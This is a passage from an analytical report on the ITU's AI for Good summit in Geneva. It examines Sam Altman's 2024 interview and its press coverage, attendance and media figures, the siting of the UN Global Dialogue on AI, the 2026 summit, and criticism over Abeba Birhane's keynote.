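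Thompson next asked about the board that had dismissed Altman in November 2023, shortly before he returned as chief executive. Two of its former members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had just argued in The Economist that nobody can trust an AI company to govern itself. Toner had also said in a podcast that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Thompson asked Altman if that was accurate.

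Altman said he disagreed "respectfully, but very significantly" with Toner's recollection and did not want to refute it line by line. He said that ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which had been available for about eight months, that OpenAI regarded the launch as a "low-key research preview", and that the company had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". But Toner's claim was specifically about ChatGPT's launch, and the directors could have discussed a general plan for releasing models and still have heard about that launch on Twitter. Altman never said that anyone had told them in advance.

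Altman was much more forthcoming about a role for the UN. Thompson recalled that Altman had once imagined a system in which everyone in the world could tell an AI their preferences, which would then inform public decisions. Altman said it would be "a great project for the UN" to start discussing how to collect humanity's preferences for AI, what a model should do by default, and how far individuals should be able to change those defaults.

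As a first step, Altman pointed to the Model Spec, OpenAI's recently published document on how its models should behave. A public rule lets people tell whether a model's behavior is a fault they can report or a deliberate choice they can argue about. In one of his examples, a model should refuse a questionable request but still translate that request from English into French if someone asks.

The UN idea would give people much less power than the elected board, because OpenAI could ignore the results of a worldwide consultation, whereas elected directors could outvote Altman. Somebody would also have to decide what to do when people want incompatible things, for example on religion or political speech. Altman suggested that there should be bounds but did not say who would set them.

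| Question | Altman's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has OpenAI solved interpretability? | No | Answered |
| Then why release stronger models? | Nobody understands brains at that level either | Answered in part |
| Should companies match capability spending with safety spending? | Nobody can clearly separate the two | Answered in part |
| Why trust OpenAI after the departures? | Its record with released models | Answered in part |
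| Why ask Johansson to be a sixth voice? | "It's not her voice" | Answered in part |
| Could ChatGPT avoid saying "I"? | OpenAI tried it and users disliked it | Answered |
| Which existing framework suits the long term? | None named; society should learn as it goes | Answered in part |
| Will the world elect a board? | "I will pass" | Declined |
| Did the board learn of ChatGPT on Twitter? | Disagrees with Toner, without a specific denial | Answered in part |
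| Should the UN collect people's preferences? | Yes | Answered |

### How the press covered the interview

AP's report, Keaten and Chan's *OpenAI’s Altman sidesteps questions about governance, Johansson at UN AI summit*, was critical. Its headline is fair on both subjects, although Altman refused outright only once. The report quotes his refusal to rebut Toner line by line but omits the part of his reply about the release plan.

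AFP covered Altman more gently, in a longer story about the summit. eNCA's version, *Humanity in 'race against time' on AI*, reports that he called cybersecurity the biggest current concern. He was less definite in the transcript, where he was asked for the first big bad effect of AI and said he didn't know if cybersecurity would be the first but wanted to "call particular attention to" it. The story leaves out the disputes over Johansson, Toner and the board. Neither agency mentioned the exchange on interpretability or Altman's suggestion for the UN, the only proposal he addressed to his hosts.

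Technology sites filled some of the gap. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has enough data to train the next generation* focused on his answers about training data. Altman had confirmed that OpenAI generated large amounts of synthetic data (text written by models) for experiments. The headline of *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024) goes too far, because Altman admitted not understanding what happens inside the models but claimed to understand their behaviour well. The article also criticises him for giving no clear answer, although "certainly have not solved" was among his clearest answers.

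In China, Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技) published a translation of the interview as *奥特曼谈AI的机遇与人类自我反思,顺便夸了中国* (2024). The headline ends by saying that Altman praised China in passing, but he had said about China only that he expected it to have its own large language model, different from the rest of the world's. The introduction also says that 10 to 20 models will "survive" worldwide, whereas Altman guessed that developers would train hundreds or thousands and that 10 or 20 would get much of the use.

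### What happened afterwards

The new safety committee was the most concrete thing Altman offered in Geneva. Its job was to advise OpenAI's board on the risks of powerful AI, according to Nover in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. Altman was one of its leaders, so he would help advise the board about his own decisions. OpenAI corrected this in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee also gained the power to delay a release. These changes answer the question about releasing stronger models better than the comparison with brains did, although the committee's members are still OpenAI directors. In December 2025, Fortune reported that the company was looking for a "head of preparedness", at a salary of $550,000, to reduce the dangers of its models.

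OpenAI did not create the elected board. In September 2024 Altman told employees that the company's non-profit structure would change the following year, according to Fortune. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its right to appoint the corporation's directors, and the public has no vote in either body.

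OpenAI has done more to seek public input on the Model Spec. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their preferences with the document, and changed some passages where the two differed. This resembles, on a small scale, what Altman had recommended to the UN, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to accept.

Altman's warning about cybersecurity has held up well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Altman was more emphatic by the following spring. In an Axios interview summarised in *OpenAI’s warning* (2026), he named cyberattacks and biological threats as near-term risks and wanted governments and companies to prepare for them together. Thompson interviewed him again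 the same month, in person at OpenAI's offices. The first topic in the contents list of The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026) is whether people's understanding of AI is keeping pace with its power.

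## Whether the two events raised the summit's public profile

A summit's profile can rise because more reporters cover it, more people attend, or governments take it more seriously. The robots and Altman could have changed one of these without affecting the others. Most of the available figures come from the ITU, which had a reason to present them favorably. In *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2024), which it sent to the member states on its governing Council three weeks before Altman's interview, the ITU said industry sponsors still paid for most of AI for Good and asked governments for voluntary contributions.

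### News coverage

The robots' effect is clearest in the news coverage. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2023 Snapshot report* (2023), more than 50 accredited journalists attended, more than 180 outlets covered the summit within a week, and the total came to over 1,600 stories and mentions. The video of the press conference got 354,000 YouTube views in two weeks, nearly 40 times the 9,400 webcast views the ITU counted for the summit itself. The two counts cover different periods, and many YouTube viewers probably left early, but neither point comes close to explaining the gap.

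The snapshot also gives a "cumulative reach" of more than 2 billion. Figures like this usually add up the full audience of every outlet that ran a story, which counts many people several times and includes people who never saw the story. The ITU's brochure for sponsors of the 2025 summit gives the same figure, "2 Billion+", for 2024. Either the total hardly changed or somebody copied it from the year before, so it can't be used to compare the attention the robots and Altman drew.

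The number of accredited media is a better measure. The same brochure lists 73 for 2024, the year of Altman's interview. For 2025, when the summit had neither Altman nor a robot press conference like the one in 2023, an ITU briefing reports more than 100 accreditation requests. Requests may outnumber accreditations, and some of those reporters may have come for another UN meeting held that week. Even so, media interest doesn't seem to have fallen after the two events. The ITU did not give its Council a count for 2019, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2023 coverage was new.

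The ITU gives the robots much of the credit. It told the Council in 2024 that the press conference "went viral on social media" and that media coverage had significantly enhanced the agency's profile. In the 2026 edition of the report, it claimed that "viral moments" raise both its visibility and its credibility. The YouTube figure supports the claim about visibility but not the one about credibility, since people also share videos of things they find ridiculous.

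### Attendance

Published attendance totals often combine in-person and online participants. UN News' *Global AI summit tackles misinformation and deepfakes* (2024) first reports "a staggering 25,000 enthusiasts" at that year's summit, but later uses the same number for an online community and says that 10,000 people registered to attend in person. The ITU counted just over 5,000 attendees. Registration was free, so most likely about half of those who registered did not attend.

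The online figures also need separating. One person who opens the webcast three times may count as three views. Members of the Neural Network, the ITU's year-round networking platform, may never have watched or attended a summit.

| Year | In person | Online audience | Neural Network members | Length and venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,300 | 6,646 webcast views | – | Four days, Geneva's international conference centre |
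| 2023 | 2,500 | 9,400 webcast views | Over 15,000 | Two days, same centre |
| 2024 | Over 5,000 | – | 35,000 | Two days plus AI Governance Day, same centre |
| 2025 | Over 11,000, including another UN event | Over 10,000 people | Over 51,000 | Four days, Palexpo |
| 2026 | Over 12,000, including another UN event | – | Over 55,000 (March) | Four days, Palexpo |

The ITU has given two attendance figures for 2023. A week after the summit, it reported more than 3,000 visitors on site, but it later reported 2,500 to the Council. "Visitors" may include exhibitors and staff, though the ITU does not explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to compare with the 2019 figure because both come from the same series.

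From 2025, the in-person attendance totals also include meetings of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a long-running UN process on digital development. The ITU (2025) reported a single figure for AI for Good and the WSIS anniversary event, which shared the Palexpo exhibition centre. Some of the apparent doubling since 2024 therefore comes from counting a second conference. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more than 10,000 delegates at AI for Good alone in 2026, but did not say whether this excluded people who came for WSIS.

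The largest proportional increase in attendance came before either event. Attendance rose from 716 in 2018 to 2,300 in 2019, when the summit moved from the ITU's headquarters to the conference centre. It grew by only 200 between 2019 and 2023.

The press conference took place on the last day of the 2023 summit, so news of the robots' answers cannot have brought anybody to it. The advance publicity could have attracted people, but the final count was no higher than the "2,500+" the ITU had forecast in *Global Summit on AI Takes Action to Ensure Artificial Intelligence Benefits Humanity*. In the ITU's survey, attendees gave informative sessions and networking as their main reasons for coming.

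Low growth in 2023 does not prove low interest. The ITU told its Council that the conference centre had reached its physical limit that year, so the total leaves out anyone who wanted to come but couldn't get a place.

Attendance doubled in 2024, the only increase whose timing fits well with the robot press conference as a cause. People who saw the videos in July 2023 had ten months to hear about the next summit and register. Altman's appearance could have added to the 2024 total only if people came because they knew he would speak. News reports about his answers came too late to add much to that total, and any effect on the following year's attendance can't be separated out because that year's figure also includes WSIS.

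### Other explanations for the growth

ChatGPT is the most obvious alternative explanation for any rise in the summit's public profile. OpenAI released it just over seven months before the robot press conference. In its publicity for the 2023 summit, the ITU acknowledged the surge of public interest that followed the release.

The 2024 Council report gives the number of requests the ITU received for collaboration on AI, a measure that does not depend on the size of a hall. There were 247 requests in 2021, 424 in 2022 and 751 in 2023. Requests grew by 72% in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and by 77% in 2023. Organisations' interest in working with the agency was therefore rising about as fast before ChatGPT and the robot press conference as afterwards.

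By May 2024 the ITU had received another 468 requests, at nearly twice the monthly rate of 2023. The robots may have contributed to the increase, but part of it could be seasonal, because the 2024 summit took place in May instead of July and organisations that want to take part probably write in the months before.

The return to meeting in person explains why a crowd came in 2023 after three years online, but not why it doubled a year later. The larger programme explains more of the growth. The ITU held 83 in-person sessions in 2019, 92 in 2023 and 102 in 2024, and its briefing lists 280 for 2025. The extra governance day in 2024 let more people pass through the same building, and the move to Palexpo then removed the limit on space. These changes are partly a response to demand, since an agency doesn't rent a bigger hall unless it expects to fill it, but that demand would have come from several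 sources.

Governments were also paying more attention to AI. The United Kingdom held the first of a series of government summits on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted later ones. In March 2024, two months before Altman's interview, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The government summits could have competed with AI for Good for ministers' time or made ministers more willing to attend it.

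The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI and ChatGPT's continuing growth all fell in the ten months between the robot press conference and the 2024 summit. The annual totals cannot be used to separate their effects from that of the robots. The ITU probably has records that would be better evidence, because they would show whether registrations and enquiries jumped in the week after the press conference. It could also ask people who register where they first heard of the summit.

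### Governments and the choice of Geneva

The summit's standing among governments rose steadily. At the 2023 summit, Mauritius, India and Mexico opened an invitation-only roundtable for more than 60 ambassadors. The AI Governance Day for ministers and regulators followed in 2024, and India asked the ITU to hold a regional AI for Good event in New Delhi that autumn. The head of the United Arab Emirates' digital regulator and France's special envoy for AI co-chaired a similar governance meeting at the 2025 summit.

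In August 2025 the General Assembly established an independent scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where every UN member could discuss rules for the technology. The first Dialogue took place at Palexpo on 6 and 7 July 2026, and AI for Good followed from 7 to 10 July. The panel presented its first report there, warning that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

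There are more ordinary reasons than the summit's fame for holding the Dialogue in Geneva. UN members had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to hold it alongside existing UN meetings. AI for Good was a large annual meeting on AI, in a city where most countries keep diplomatic missions. The ITU had also helped to lead the UN's internal working group on AI since 2020.

The ITU also made its case directly to the diplomats leading the negotiations. It invited them to a working breakfast in Geneva in February 2025 and told them about its work on AI, according to the August 2025 edition of its Council report. It later joined UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office in the Dialogue's joint secretariat. None of these documents gives the negotiators' reason for choosing Geneva, but location, timing and institutional experience are enough to explain the choice, even if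 the robot press conference and the Altman interview played no part.

The choice is also not permanent, as the Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). This looks more like the UN sharing the meeting between its two main centres than a decision that the Dialogue belongs at AI for Good.

### The summit of July 2026

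The 2026 summit drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, about 9% more than the year before. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) called this a visitor record. The increase is more impressive than it looks because the ITU charged a participation fee for the first time. However, not everyone had to pay, since government delegations, UN agencies, civil society organisations and people under 18 still got in free.

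The organisers still invited famous guests. The speakers listed in the ITU (2026) presentation to its Council included the singer John Legend, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Nicholas Thompson, Altman's interviewer. The most senior newcomers sat on the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met at the summit. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The ITU also announced a focus group on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to work on digital identity and on keeping the agents accountable.

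Robots remained a reliable way to get a picture into the news. In 2024, UN News interviewed the robot Desdemona about deepfakes, and it offered to help detect them. The ITU also arranged for Omeife, a humanoid robot from Africa, to appear at its symposium for telecommunications regulators that year. For the 2026 exhibition, the ITU promised journalists more than 200 demonstrations and listed "humanoid and service robots" first. The presentation to the Council advertised a robot cellist and the first robot to make raclette.

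Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026) is a set of eight pictures, five of which show robots. The first shows a dancing robot from the Chinese company AgiBot, and another shows a robot performing martial arts. None of the eight shows a minister or a session on standards. This supports the idea that robots attract photographers, which the 2023 press conference had already demonstrated, but the robots may still do little for the work the summit is meant to promote.

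### Criticism of the summit

Greater visibility also brought the ITU unwanted attention. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote at the 2025 summit. Goudarzi (2025) reported in *AI for good, with caveats*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the organisers asked Birhane to change the talk hours before it began. By Birhane's account, they wanted changes to slides that mentioned Israel, Palestine and genocide or criticised technology companies. Birhane later published the original slides.

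The story spread quickly. It was the top story in Geneva Solutions' *Daily Brief* newsletter of 10 July (Jefford, 2025), under a headline about censorship of criticism of Israel and big tech. The magazine Coda Story published a shortened version of Birhane's own article and added the ITU's reply that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. According to Coda Story, the agency did not deny demanding cuts. The reply describes a general policy, which does not rule out a request for cuts from one speaker. Birhane told the magazine that nobody from the ITU had been in touch or apologised.

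Birhane, in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, also questioned whom the summit benefits, and listed "parading robots" and promoting commercial products among its possible purposes. Birhane counted the speakers on the main stage and found that 45% came from industry and less than 10% from academia and civil society combined. The count supports the complaint about who gets heard, but it doesn't show that a company asked for the changes to the keynote. The organisers could have had diplomatic reasons for avoiding the subject of Israel. Still, a summit that depends on corporate sponsors has a conflict of interest when a speaker criticises technology companies, and the ITU's reply didn't address it.

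In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), civil society groups and individuals made a milder version of the complaint. They welcomed the new Global Commission but pressed the ITU to give civil society a meaningful part in it. The ITU had offered two free passes to each NGO accredited at the UN in Geneva, which let their staff attend the summit but gave them no say in the commission's work.
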